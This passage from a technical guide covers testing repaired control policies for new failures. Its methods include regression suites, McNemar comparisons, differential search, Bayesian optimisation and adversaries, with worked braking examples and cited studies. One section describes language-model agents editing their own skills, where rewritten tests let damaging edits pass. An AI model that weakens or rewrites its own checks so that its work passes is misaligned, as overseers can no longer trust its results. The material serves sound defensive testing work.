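(1/N) × the sum of |new action − old action|.

The average distance between the old and repaired policies' commands can be tiny even when the repair has created a serious failure. Suppose the repaired braking controller differs from the old one only in the new failing patch, which covers 0.1% of the square of starting states, and its command there is too low by 0.5. The average distance over states spread evenly across the square is 0.0005. A harmless change of 0.0005 in every state would give the same average.

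In the aircraft network, the repair that broke 66% of the correct regions changed the outputs by only 0.0031 on average, where the largest possible change is 1. The network's advice depends only on which of five scores is highest, so a very small change can alter the advice where two scores are nearly equal. Fu and Li averaged over the training data, and the change may have been larger in the regions that broke.

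A large average distance does not prove that a repair is unsafe. Even the controllers that changed most in Kresse and colleagues' retraining passed verification.

The largest difference between the two policies' actions is harder to hide among many unchanged cases than the average difference, but random sampling can miss it. Even a small maximum difference matters if the old policy passed narrowly. For a car closing at 20 metres per second, braking at 7.9 instead of 8 metres per second squared adds about 0.3 metres to the stopping distance. A run that had passed with a robustness of 0.2 metres would now fail, while one with a robustness of 3 metres would still pass. Testers should therefore compare the change in actions with the robustness of the old runs.

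Comparing the old and new policies on states from the old policy's runs shows whether familiar behaviour has changed, but it misses states that only the new policy reaches. Testers can also record the states in the new policy's runs and calculate what the old policy would have done in each.

Comparing whole runs can reveal changes that are not obvious when comparing single actions. Over three rounds of repair, the median peak altitude of Wu and colleagues' drone rose from 10 to 36 metres, because many of the repairs make it climb over obstacles. The benchmark counts those flights as successes, but an operator with a height limit might not. When Wu and colleagues capped the altitude at 15 metres above the start on 999 routes, the gain in success rate shrank from 16.2 to 13.2 percentage points.

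## Replaying old failures and old successes

Comparing actions shows where a repair has changed a policy, but not whether the policy is still safe there. To check that, testers replay a regression suite, a stored set of scenarios run on every new version of the policy. A good suite has four groups of scenarios.

| Group | Braking example | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every recorded counterexample | The twenty recorded failures | The repair missed a known failure |
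| Scenarios close to a counterexample | The same twenty, with the gap or speed shifted by 0.01 or 0.02 | The repair works only at isolated points |
| Past successes | 500 random passes, plus the 500 with the lowest robustness | The repair caused a new failure |
| Held-out scenarios | 1,000 random scenarios that the developers never see | The repair does not generalise, or it caused a new failure |

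### Building the suite

For each scenario, testers should store the starting state, the seed and the simulator version. They should also store the verdict and robustness for every version of the policy they have run on it. If the simulator has changed since a failure was recorded, testers should rerun the old policy too. If the old policy now passes, a pass by the new policy is no evidence that the repair worked.

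Testing scenarios close to a counterexample shows whether the repair fixed a whole region or only the recorded points. In the braking example, some of the shifted copies will fall just outside the old failing region, so they can also show whether the repair made the policy worse there.

The suite should include extra past successes with low robustness, since they are the easiest to break. It should also include ordinary successes, since a repair can break scenarios that the old policy passed easily. Random successes can still miss a small problem. In the braking example, the new failing patch covers 0.1% of the square, so 500 random successes would probably include none from it.

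A test suite built around one policy's weak points may be too easy for the next policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) points out that most testing methods tailor their scenarios to the policy under test, so it is unclear how relevant those scenarios are to other policies. The paper's method uses several policies to choose scenarios that are solvable, varied and difficult. Testers with several older versions of a policy could use them to choose scenarios in the same way.

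### Why developers should not see every scenario

Developers keep changing the policy until it passes the scenarios they are working on, so passing those scenarios is weak evidence about any others. Suppose a patch makes the car brake hard along the exact paths of twenty recorded failures and changes nothing else. The car now passes all twenty, but it still fails in almost all the unrecorded scenarios where it failed before.

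Testers should choose the held-out scenarios before the repair begins and keep them from the developers. If they also hold out some of the recorded failures, they should hold out whole clusters of similar failures. Otherwise a held-out failure may be almost identical to one used in the repair, and the repaired policy will probably pass that test for that reason alone.

Once developers have trained on a held-out failure, it becomes an ordinary counterexample, and testers need to replace it with a new scenario. From the second round of repair onward, Wu and colleagues mix the previous round's repairs into the training so that the drone does not forget them. This may protect the earlier fixes, but it means those repairs can't serve as independent evidence. Even if developers see only the overall score on the held-out set, each new attempt gives them another chance to pass by luck.

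### Testing a game-playing agent from dangerous states

A study from Graz University of Technology shows what can happen when researchers use the same tests to guide a repair and to evaluate it. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. by running and jumping to the right. They counted losing a life as a safety violation.

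The tests came from the game levels, so they did not depend on one agent's failures. A search program tried sequences of moves until one finished the level. Whenever Mario died, the program went back to an earlier point and tried different moves. Each of these points is dangerous but escapable, because some moves from there led to death and others to the end of the level.

Each test replays the moves that lead to one of these points and then lets the agent play for a fixed number of steps. At each step, a random action has a 1% chance of replacing the agent's choice, so repeated runs also cover nearby situations. Level 3 had 31 tests and level 4 had 16.

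For the repair, a second search found many successful ways to play the level. Tappler and colleagues kept only the steps near the failed tests. They retrained the agent on a mixture of these steps and its own experience, gradually raising the share of these steps from zero to half so that the policy would not change abruptly. Then they ran the tests again. They did this five times for each level, always starting from the same trained agent.

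On level 4, the first round of repair fixed most of the failed tests but caused other tests to fail, and the agent became less safe overall. Replaying only the original failures would have made this repair look successful. The method's second round trains on the old and new failures together. After that round, only one test still failed, in three of the five runs.

On level 3, the agent passed nearly every test after the first round, but its game score was low because it was failing at a point where the suite had no test. Tappler and colleagues noticed this from the length of the games and added successful play near that point to the training data. The score then improved and the test failure rate stayed low. A held-out set drawn from the whole level might have exposed the problem without relying on the score.

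Another 15,000 games of training alone did not make the original agent safer on level 3, and made it less safe on level 4. Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent that has to cross rooms containing lava. They report that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, but the axis of their chart stops at 0.03, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Comparing the policies scenario by scenario

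Suppose the developers try a different repair of the braking controller, and testers run both policies on the 1,000 held-out scenarios with the same seeds and simulator version. The old policy fails 40 scenarios and the new one fails 5.

| | New policy passes | New policy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy passes | 956 | 4 | 960 |
| Old policy fails | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 995 | 5 | 1,000 |

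The number of failures falls by 35, which hides the four new ones. The repair fixed 39 failures, left one and caused four.

The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results, estimates whether luck could explain the improvement. It uses only the 43 scenarios in which the two policies got different results. If fixes and new failures were equally likely, each of the 43 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, is

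p = 2 × [C(43,0) + C(43,1) + C(43,2) + C(43,3) + C(43,4)] / 2⁴³,

where C(43,k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios out of 43. The sum in brackets is 136,698, so p is about 0.00000003, or 3 in 100 million. Luck is a very poor explanation for the improvement.

This calculation assumes that testers drew the scenarios independently. If they had used recorded failures and close copies of them, all 39 fixes might have come from one small region, and the evidence would be much weaker. The comparison would also be biased against the old policy, which cannot outperform the repaired one on scenarios chosen because it failed them.

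A tiny p-value is evidence only that the repair fixes more scenarios than it breaks, so it does not make the four new failures acceptable. A repair that fixed 400 scenarios and broke 200 would have an even smaller p-value. The test also gives every failure the same weight. The 39 fixed scenarios might have been runs in which the gap narrowly fell below 2 metres, while the four new failures might be collisions at high speed. In a deterministic simulator, each of the four is a confirmed counterexample, regardless of the results in the other 996 scenarios. Four new failures in a random sample of 1,000 also suggest that there are more among the untested scenarios.

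Testers should therefore report new failures separately from the total, examine each one and add it to the suite. They should also decide before the comparison how many new failures they would accept, and how severe those could be.

Real results can hide new failures in the same way. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 parking scenarios from an agent's training log on the finished agent. Of these, 71 recorded failures now passed and 20 recorded passes now failed, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The old verdicts came from many versions of the agent, so this is not a clean comparison of two policies. But 91 of those verdicts were wrong for the finished agent, which shows why testers should record which version produced each one.

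### Searching for scenarios where the new policy is worse

Random scenarios are an inefficient way to find rare new failures. Differential search runs both policies on each scenario and uses the results to look for others in which the new policy does worse than the old one. A simple objective is to maximise

old robustness − new robustness,

counting only runs that the new policy fails. Three invented scenarios show why this restriction matters, and why it may not be enough.

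| Scenario | Old robustness | New robustness | Difference | min(old, −new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | −1 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

Without the restriction, the search would choose A, which the new policy still passes. With it, the search would choose C, which the old policy also failed, though less badly. Testers may want to know about C, but only B is a new failure.

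To search only for new failures, testers can apply the rules for combining requirements to the condition "the old policy passes and the new policy fails". Its robustness is the smaller of the old policy's robustness and the negative of the new policy's robustness. In the table, this value is positive only for B. It also helps guide the search before testers find any failure, because it rises as the new policy gets closer to failing in scenarios that the old policy passes comfortably.

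Some differential searches deliberately include differences that have nothing to do with safety. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a second agent on records of the first agent's test runs, then looks for starting states from which the second agent earns more reward than the first. It found an average of 2,518 such cases per task across five simulated control tasks. Its experiments counted any shortfall in reward, however small, so if the same search were applied to a repaired policy, a few safety failures could be hard to find among thousands of harmless differences.

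### Comparing two aircraft collision-avoidance systems

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that detects other aircraft nearby and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. During that development, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for encounters that TCAS handled safely and ACAS X did not, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The same method works for a repaired policy, although ACAS X has different internal logic from TCAS and is not a repaired version of it.

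Their program runs two copies of a flight simulator that differ only in the avoidance system. At each step, both copies receive the same random seed, which determines how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. A tree search chooses the seeds, trying many sequences and returning more often to those that scored well. A sequence's score rises by a large fixed amount if ACAS X fails and falls by the same amount if TCAS fails. If neither fails, the score is the closest distance between the aircraft under TCAS minus the closest distance under ACAS X, which is much like old robustness minus new robustness. The score also includes the logarithm of each step's probability, so the search favours more likely encounters.

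The developers of ACAS X already knew about failures in which a pilot accelerates hard against the system's instruction. Lee and colleagues penalized these failures to steer the search toward others. Testers can do the same after a repair, when the search keeps returning one known failure instead of others.

The search covered 2,700 starting encounters. Searching from each one took three hours on one processor, twice as long as searching a single system. The search kept the ten best sequences from each encounter, or 27,000 in total. Of these, 28 contained a failure of ACAS X, and they came from only 10 of the starting encounters.

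Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, also reversed the search to look for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, and found 39 failures from 22 starting encounters. Neither this count nor the earlier one is a failure rate, because the search steers towards failures and sequences from the same start can be very similar. To compare failure rates, they cite simulations of three large sets of encounters, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a failure by 17% to 54%. ACAS X was therefore safer overall, but it still failed in some encounters that TCAS handled.

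In one of those encounters, two aircraft were each moving vertically toward the other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they passed each other's altitude before the instructions could take effect. ACAS X then strengthened its instructions in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back together. TCAS gave no instruction, and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues link such cases to ACAS X deliberately waiting longer before alerting pilots, so that it gives fewer unnecessary alerts. They judged all the ACAS X failures from this search to be very rare in real flight.

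The two simulations don't always stay comparable, because once the avoidance systems give different instructions, the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in each. Part of the difference in outcome may then come from the pilots. For a repaired policy, testers can check this by recording the exact disturbances in the failed run and replaying them with the old policy.

A simpler method is to search the new system alone and then replay each failure on the old one. This saves running the old system on every scenario, but the search has no way to avoid scenarios that both systems fail.

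### Checking the steps as well as the outcome

A repair can remove a necessary step without changing the outcome of any stored scenario. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language-model agents that edit their own skills. A skill is a stored set of instructions, tool calls or code that the agent can reuse. The model's weights stay fixed, but an edit that improves one task can break others that use the same skill.

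One method keeps records of up to 64 past runs of each skill, and a language model turns these into eight tests. Outcome tests check the answer, trace tests check the steps the agent took, and negative tests check that the agent doesn't repeat mistakes from earlier failed runs. The agent may keep an edit that passes all eight. The method rejects an edit at once if it fails more than four tests marked as critical. After any other failure, the agent gets up to three attempts to correct the edit against the same tests.

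One of their examples is a skill that removes duplicate passages from search results and then ranks the rest. An edit improves the ranking but accidentally drops the removal step. If the stored searches contain no duplicates, the answers still look right, but a trace test catches the missing step.

Yi and colleagues measured the benefit on 300 harmful edits and 300 harmless ones that they had not used in writing tests or in repair. Outcome tests alone missed 20% of the harmful edits and rejected 13% of the harmless ones. The full suite missed 11% and rejected 8%. It was weakest on edits that narrowed a skill to suit the latest task, missing 14% of them.

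Trace tests could also be useful for controllers. For example, an altitude test would detect that Wu and colleagues' drone flew higher after it was repaired.

The experiments also support keeping some tests hidden. Yi and colleagues tried a simpler suite that required each answer to match a stored answer exactly. The edited skills passed 97.2% of the tests used during editing but only 71.0% of the reworded versions that the researchers had kept back. With the full method, the figures were 96.1% and 90.3%.

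Changing the tests during a repair made them less reliable. When the tests stayed fixed, 9% of the edits that the method accepted after a correction still damaged performance on older tasks. The share rose to 24% when a model wrote new tests to suit each corrected edit.

Even a fixed suite mainly protects the tasks it covers. On one benchmark, an accepted edit worsened the result on 4% of old tasks that resembled a stored test, compared with 18% of the others. Over 1,000 rounds of editing, the suite reduced the loss of accuracy on old tasks from 18.7 to 7.3 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy on new tasks by 1.5 points.

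Separate tests can also miss problems that arise when two changes interact. When agents edited two skills that shared code, testing each skill separately kept both working in 71.2% of cases, and adding a joint test raised this to 81.6%. Developers who make two repairs at once should therefore test the combined policy, even if each repair passed its own tests.

A regression suite can also preserve old mistakes. Yi and colleagues recorded faulty answers as correct for 60 skills, then supplied the proper fixes. The suite blocked 31% of the fixes because they contradicted the stored answers. That share fell to 8% when the method dropped any outcome test that conflicted with an answer known to be right. That rule requires a reliable answer from outside the suite. Without one, developers could remove a valid test just because their repair fails it.

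## Searching the repaired policy again with Bayesian optimisation

A repaired policy that passes its regression suite can still fail in scenarios the suite doesn't contain, so testers also need to search again for failures. Unlike random sampling, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, which matters when one accurate simulation takes minutes or hours. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), for example, uses it to look for critical traffic scenarios.

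### How the search chooses a scenario

The search is a loop:

1. Run a few scenarios, usually random ones, and record their robustness.
2. Fit a statistical model, normally a Gaussian process, to the results.
3. Use the model to predict the robustness of untested scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Run the scenario with the highest expected improvement, a score that combines the two.
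5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown robustness values as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. Values at similar scenarios are strongly correlated, and values at very different scenarios are almost independent. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between two scenarios a and b. A common choice is

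k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades with distance.

Let y be the list of robustness values measured so far and μ the value that testers expect before any run. K is the table of correlations between the scenarios already run, and k is the list of correlations between those scenarios and a new one. If the simulator is deterministic and the initial standard deviation is 1, the prediction m and its variance σ² are

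m = μ + kᵀK⁻¹(y − μ)

σ² = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k.

The prediction is a weighted combination of past results in which nearby runs usually count most. The uncertainty is zero at a scenario already run and grows with distance from it. If the simulator is noisy, testers add the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

Expected improvement measures how far a run is likely to push robustness below r, the lowest value found so far. A run that ends above r counts as an improvement of zero. Averaged over the model's normal distribution, the improvement is

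EI = (r − m)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (r − m)/σ,

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. The score rises when the prediction is lower and also when it is less certain.

Suppose testers of the braking controller fix the closing speed and search only over the gap, with ℓ = 0.2, μ = 1 metre and an initial standard deviation of 1 metre. Two runs give a robustness of 0.4 at a gap of 0.2 and 1.2 at a gap of 0.6. For these runs, K⁻¹(y − μ) works out as −0.639 and 0.286. A gap of 0 has correlations of 0.607 and 0.011 with them, so its predicted robustness is

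1 + 0.607 × (−0.639) + 0.011 × 0.286 = 0.62.

The same calculation for three other gaps gives the following table.

| Gap | Predicted robustness | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The search tests a gap of 0 because it has the best combination of a low prediction and high uncertainty, although a gap of 0.1 has a lower prediction and the prediction for a gap of 1 is more uncertain.

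Suppose that run passes with a robustness of 0.9, and that the repair has created a failing patch at gaps of 0.10 to 0.13. For a gap of 0.115, in the middle of the patch, the updated model predicts a robustness of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.17. This implies a chance of failure of about 1 in 3,000, although the policy fails there. The expected improvement is only about 0.01, so the search tests other gaps. A length scale of 0.2 is an assumption that robustness changes slowly, but the patch is only 0.03 wide. Search tools often estimate the length scale from the data, but if every run misses the patch, the data contain no evidence for a shorter one.

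### A separate model for each part of the requirement

The rule for "and" takes the smallest of several margins, and the rule for "or" takes the largest. The result has a kink wherever a different margin becomes the smallest or largest, and a smooth model fits kinks badly. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each margin. For each margin, they calculate a pessimistic value by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the prediction. They combine these values with the same rules and run the scenario with the lowest result.

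They tried this on the larger of sin(w) + 0.65 and cos(w) + 0.65, for w between 0 and 10. This function is negative on only about 1.6% of the range, and its lowest value is about −0.06. In all 15 repeats, the search with separate models settled on the minimum after about five steps. With a single model, it took more than 35 steps, and in five repeats it had not settled there after 50.

Bayesian optimisation can find fewer counterexamples than random sampling when its model fits badly. Ghosh and colleagues compared 200 guided runs with 200 random ones on a version of Mountain Car, and repeated the comparison ten times. For one of the two controllers they tested, the search with a single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling, and the search with separate models found far more than either.

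### Excluding failures that the search has already found

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for a single lowest point, so a severe failure that remains after the repair can keep it from finding a milder new one. In *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues remove each failing region from the search space once they have found it.

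To find the edges of a failing region, the method squares the robustness. Squaring makes the failing values positive, so the squared function is lowest where robustness is zero, which is where failure begins. The method then runs a second search along each scenario parameter for the nearest zero on each side of the counterexample. It cuts out the box between these zeros and searches the remaining pieces separately.

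They illustrate this with the function sin(2πW/1600), for W from 0 to 5,000. The search finds a minimum at 1,200 and zeros on either side of it, at 800 and 1,600. It removes the interval between those zeros, then searches from 0 to 800 and from 1,600 to 5,000, where it finds the other minima at 2,800 and 4,400.

With two or more parameters, a box can fit a failing region poorly. A box around a circular region also removes the corners outside the circle, which make up 21% of the box and could contain a separate failure. If the region is a thin diagonal strip, the box covers only a small part of it, and the search may count the rest as new failures. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found all 512 failing regions of a test function with ten parameters, but those regions were boxes.

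They also searched a simulation in which a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars. They found several different collisions, but none when the car braked at more than 5 metres per second squared, and concluded that braking harder than this would be safe. The search doesn't establish that, because the car's radar reached only 15 metres, and a car braking at 5 metres per second squared from 60 kilometres per hour, the top speed tested, needs about 28 metres to stop. Whether it hits the pedestrian then depends on timing, and the search may not have tried a timing that causes a collision.

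After a repair, testers should return every excluded box to the search space. The boxes mark where the old policy failed, and the new policy may still fail there.

### Reusing data from the old search

Old counterexamples and old runs that passed narrowly are useful starting points for the new search, but testers should add random ones too. If all the early runs lie in the old failing region, the model has no data on the places where the old policy passed, and those are the only places where the repair could have introduced a failure.

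Old robustness values are riskier to reuse because they describe a different policy. A model that treated them as results for the new policy would predict failures where the repair has worked and successes where it has done damage. Testers can run the old scenarios again, or they can model the two policies as related:

new robustness = old robustness + difference.

This resembles the formula for combining a fast simulator with a more accurate one, with the old policy in place of the fast simulator. *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Tighineanu, Skubch and colleagues, 2021) compares several models of this kind. One Gaussian process describes the old function and another describes the difference between the old and new functions. Before any new runs, the variance of a prediction is the old model's variance plus the variance of the difference.

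Some methods save computation by keeping the old model's prediction and dropping its uncertainty. Suppose the old model predicts a robustness of 1.5 in a barely explored part of the search space, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. The combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.85, which leaves about a 4% chance of failure. Without the old uncertainty, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the chance appears to be 1 in 3.5 million, so the search would be unlikely to test that part of the space.

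Tighineanu and colleagues found that models that carried over the uncertainty from old data usually did better, except when old data were so plentiful that little uncertainty remained. When they tuned the settings of a standard classifier, the best model reached a good result more than three times as fast as a search without old data. Old data are harder to use for finding new failures. Good settings for one task are often good for a similar task, but wherever the repaired policy has a new failure, the old policy either passed or was not tested.

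*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested reusing an adversary from one version of a system to the next. The adversary is a second policy, trained to choose disturbances that make the system fail. In one experiment, the system was a simulated car whose blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. Retraining only the last layer of the previous adversary gave the search a head start, but in three of the four experiments the retrained adversary ended up worse than one trained from scratch.

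A method that learned when to rely on old adversaries and when on a fresh one did better. In some of the driving tasks it needed less than a tenth of the training steps. Corso and Kochenderfer left it to later work to study which kinds of failure each adversary found, so their results don't show whether reuse makes a search overlook new kinds. Testers who reuse old data should therefore run at least one search without it.

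### A full cycle of search, repair and renewed search

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta applied these ideas to four simulated control tasks, using original policies that had already reached a high reward. They gave each search 200 runs and used a separate model for each part of the requirement. Where the seed was fixed, they also excluded failures already found. The table shows the average number of counterexamples over 20 repeated searches of the original policies, alongside results for random and grid searches with the same number of runs.

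| Task | Main requirement | What the search varied | Random | Grid | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | Limits on cart position, momentum and pole angle | Starting state, pole mass and length, force | 123.7 | 159 | 174.4 |
| Pendulum | Total reward above −300, to prevent a second swing | Starting angle and speeds | 2 | 11 | 80.1 |
| Two-legged walker | Does not fall over or move backwards | Body angle and velocity | 35.6 | 39 | 40.6 |
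| Lunar lander | Lands near the flags and upright | Starting position and velocity | 1.7 | 3 | 40.85 |

The guided search found far more failures than random sampling for the pendulum and the lander, but only about five more for the walker. For pole balancing, even random sampling found failures in 62% of runs. As printed, one requirement for that task is that the pole must lean by more than 0.2. A perfectly upright pole would violate this, so the inequality is probably the wrong way round.

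To repair the policy, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta take each failed run and find the first state where the policy's action violates the requirement. They then train a new sub-policy from the states just before it. In their small grid example, an agent moves left into a forbidden square. They go back one square and train the agent to move up instead, into a row that leads safely to the goal.

The sub-policy's reward is the ordinary task reward plus ten times the robustness, so a violation with a robustness of −0.3 lowers the reward by 3 points. The repair method lets the trained sub-policy act on the failed runs and keeps its actions only where the whole run now meets the requirement. Finally, it makes the original policy more likely to choose those actions.

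They considered letting the sub-policy override the original at dangerous moments, but expected this to change behaviour more and earn less reward. Instead they modified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training method behind the original policies. PPO normally maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The ratio is the probability of an action under the policy being trained, divided by its probability before the update. A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. "Clip" limits the ratio to the stated range, with ε set to 0.2. Once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, so each update stays small.

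In the modified version, the ratio is the original policy's probability divided by the sub-policy's, and A is always 1. The objective is then the smaller of the ratio and 1.2. Suppose the sub-policy pushes the cart left with probability 0.6 and the original policy does so with probability 0.15. The ratio is 0.25, and the update can raise the original policy's probability to 0.72, where the ratio reaches 1.2.

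Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta describe the repaired policy as close to the original, but the clip no longer ensures this, because it compares the policy with the sub-policy instead of with its own earlier version. The update also trains only on failed runs. Only the starting weights and the short training of 20,000 to 80,000 steps help to preserve the rest of the policy's behaviour. Searching the repaired policy again is therefore essential.

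### Comparing four ways to train a safer policy

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared the repaired policy, which they call policy D, with three policies trained from scratch. All four had a penalty for violations. Policy A never trained on the counterexamples, policy B trained only on them, and policy C trained on both the counterexamples and the original training runs. Each cell shows the number of failures found and the number of training steps. Policy D's step count includes the sub-policy and the update but not the training of the original policy.

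| Task | A: penalty only | B: counterexamples only | C: original runs and counterexamples | D: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 179; 900,000 | 52; 150,000 | 0; 1 million | 0; 230,000 |
| Pendulum | 89; 1.6 million | 102; 850,000 | 0; 1.8 million | 89; 870,000 |
| Two-legged walker | 45; 7.5 million | 145; 2.8 million | 41; 8 million | 0; 2.82 million |
| Lunar lander | 42; 1.1 million | 18; 400,000 | 5; 1.2 million | 0; 420,000 |

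Policy B had failures that the original policy lacked, which Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta attribute to the missing ordinary runs. It also had more failures in total than the original on both the pendulum and the walker. Policy B is the sub-policy that guides the repair, so on the walker the repair copied actions from a policy that failed in 145 of 200 test runs. The repair can still work because it uses only policy B's successful corrections of the failed runs.

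Adding the original training runs did not always solve the problem. Policy C had no failures on two tasks but still had 41 on the walker, about as many as the original policy.

The pendulum result for policy D is contradictory. According to the text, the search found no counterexamples in the repaired policies after 200 runs, but the table lists 89 for the pendulum. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta do not explain the discrepancy in their supplement. Policy A has the same figure in the same row, so the 89 could be a copying error. If it is correct, the repaired policy did slightly worse than the original, which had about 80 failures. The results therefore support a successful repair on three of the four tasks, but it is unclear whether the repair worked on the pendulum.

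### What the renewed search tested

The repeat search used the same requirement, bounds and search method as before. On the lander, the number of failures fell from about 41 to none, which is good evidence that the repair removed the failures this search could find. The search would probably also have found any large new failing regions within the bounds.

The result is weaker evidence about failures that the method tends to miss. If the first search missed a narrow failing region, the repair had no counterexample from that region to use, and a second search with the same settings is likely to miss it again. The second search could also miss a narrow failure introduced by the repair. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method assumes the requirement is smooth and continuous and gives no formal guarantee. They report averages over 20 searches for the original policies but only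 a single count for each repaired one. They compare their method with random and grid search only on the original policies.

In a follow-up study, *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023) repaired policies that control several robots or cars at once and retested them in much the same way. They tested the repaired policy that controls a team of walking robots with another 200 runs of Bayesian optimisation, and every run passed. They present this as demonstrating that the repair introduced no new counterexamples, but it shows only that this search found none.

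The study also gives two reasons to search every part of the requirement again. First, fixing one part can break another. In a grid example, teaching one agent to avoid a burning square makes it collide with another agent. Second, the 2021 repair method left some known failures uncorrected when Gangopadhyay and colleagues applied it to their multi-agent tasks. Their improved method corrected all but ten, which occurred in a task with a four-legged robot and began in states from which no policy could have recovered.

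### Making the renewed search harder to pass

Testers should repeat the search with several seeds, because a search can miss a failure if its starting runs are unlucky. A counterexample from any of the searches shows that the repaired policy can still fail. If one search has a 60% chance of missing a particular failure, five independent searches have about an 8% chance of all missing it.

More seeds help much less if every search tends to miss the same failures, so at least one search should use different settings or a different method. In the braking example, the model with a length scale of 0.2 gave the middle of the failing patch a 1 in 3,000 chance of failure. With a length scale of 0.03, the same three runs would leave a chance of about 16%, so the search would be more likely to test there. But each run would then reveal less about nearby points, so the search would need many more runs.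 Testers could also replace expected improvement with the pessimistic values of Ghosh and colleagues, or use a search that does not rely on a Gaussian process.

A random search with the same budget shows whether the guided search is worth using. The benefit can be small. In a 25-step search on a pole-balancing task, Shahrooei and colleagues found that the lowest robustness averaged −0.0994 with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and −0.0980 with random search. If random sampling finds a failure that the guided search missed, the guided search's model probably fits poorly. Random sampling also doesn't depend on smoothness, and testers can use it to estimate how common failures are.

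Random search is not an adequate replacement for Bayesian optimisation. Ghosh and colleagues repeated a random search of 200 runs ten times on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Three of the ten searches found no counterexample, although counterexamples existed.

Testers can check the whole search set-up by planting a failure. They change a copy of the repaired policy so that it brakes too weakly in one small region of the search space, and they don't tell the people running the search where that region is. If the search misses it, finding no real failure of that size is only weak evidence that none exists.

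## Training new adversaries against the repaired policy

Bayesian optimisation works best when a few numbers, such as the initial gap and the closing speed, describe the whole scenario. But some failures depend on what happens later in the run. Suppose the braking controller works well when the car ahead drives at a steady speed, but reacts too late if that car brakes, speeds up until the controller releases its own brakes, and then brakes hard. A search that varies only the starting state will never produce this failure.

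Testers could add to the scenario the acceleration of the car ahead at every step. At ten steps per second, a 10-second run has 100 extra parameters. Even with two options per step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. A Gaussian process also needs runs that lie near each other. With the earlier length scale of 0.2, two random scenarios a typical distance apart have a correlation of about 0.12 with one parameter and about 10⁻⁹⁰ with 100. A longer length scale would raise the correlation, but using one would mean assuming that narrow failures do not exist.

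An adversary is a second policy that chooses the disturbances. It can instead learn a rule, such as braking hard as soon as the controller lets go, and the same rule may work from many starting gaps.

### The adversary's state, actions and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, making actions more likely if they led to a high reward. For the braking controller, testers could set up the adversary like this:

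- Its state is the gap, the closing speed and the controller's current braking force.
- Its action is the acceleration of the car ahead for the next tenth of a second, within the limits of a real car.
- Its reward is 100 if the gap falls below 2 metres, and otherwise the negative of the run's robustness.

The second part of the reward matters early in training, when the adversary has not yet caused a failure. A run with a robustness of 0.5 scores −0.5 and one with a robustness of 6 scores −6, so the adversary can learn to get closer to a failure before it first causes one. The repaired policy stays fixed during training so that any failure found is a failure of the version under test.

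With this reward, the adversary may learn to drive absurdly. Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing, the method used in the comparison of ACAS X and TCAS, to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Its reward includes the logarithm of each step's probability, so testers need a model of how probable each disturbance is.

Suppose a run has 20 steps and two sequences both end in a collision. In the first, the car ahead drives normally for 18 steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and does something very unusual in the other two, each with a probability of 0.001. In the second, it drives slightly erratically throughout, with a probability of 0.6 at every step. The log probabilities add up to −15.7 for the first sequence and −10.2 for the second, so the adversary selects the second, which is about 240 times as likely.

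The reward for a failure has to be large enough to outweigh these penalties. A run without a collision, with a probability of 0.9 at every step, scores −2.1. If the reward for a collision were only 5, the erratic sequence would score −5.2, and the adversary would score higher by never causing a collision.

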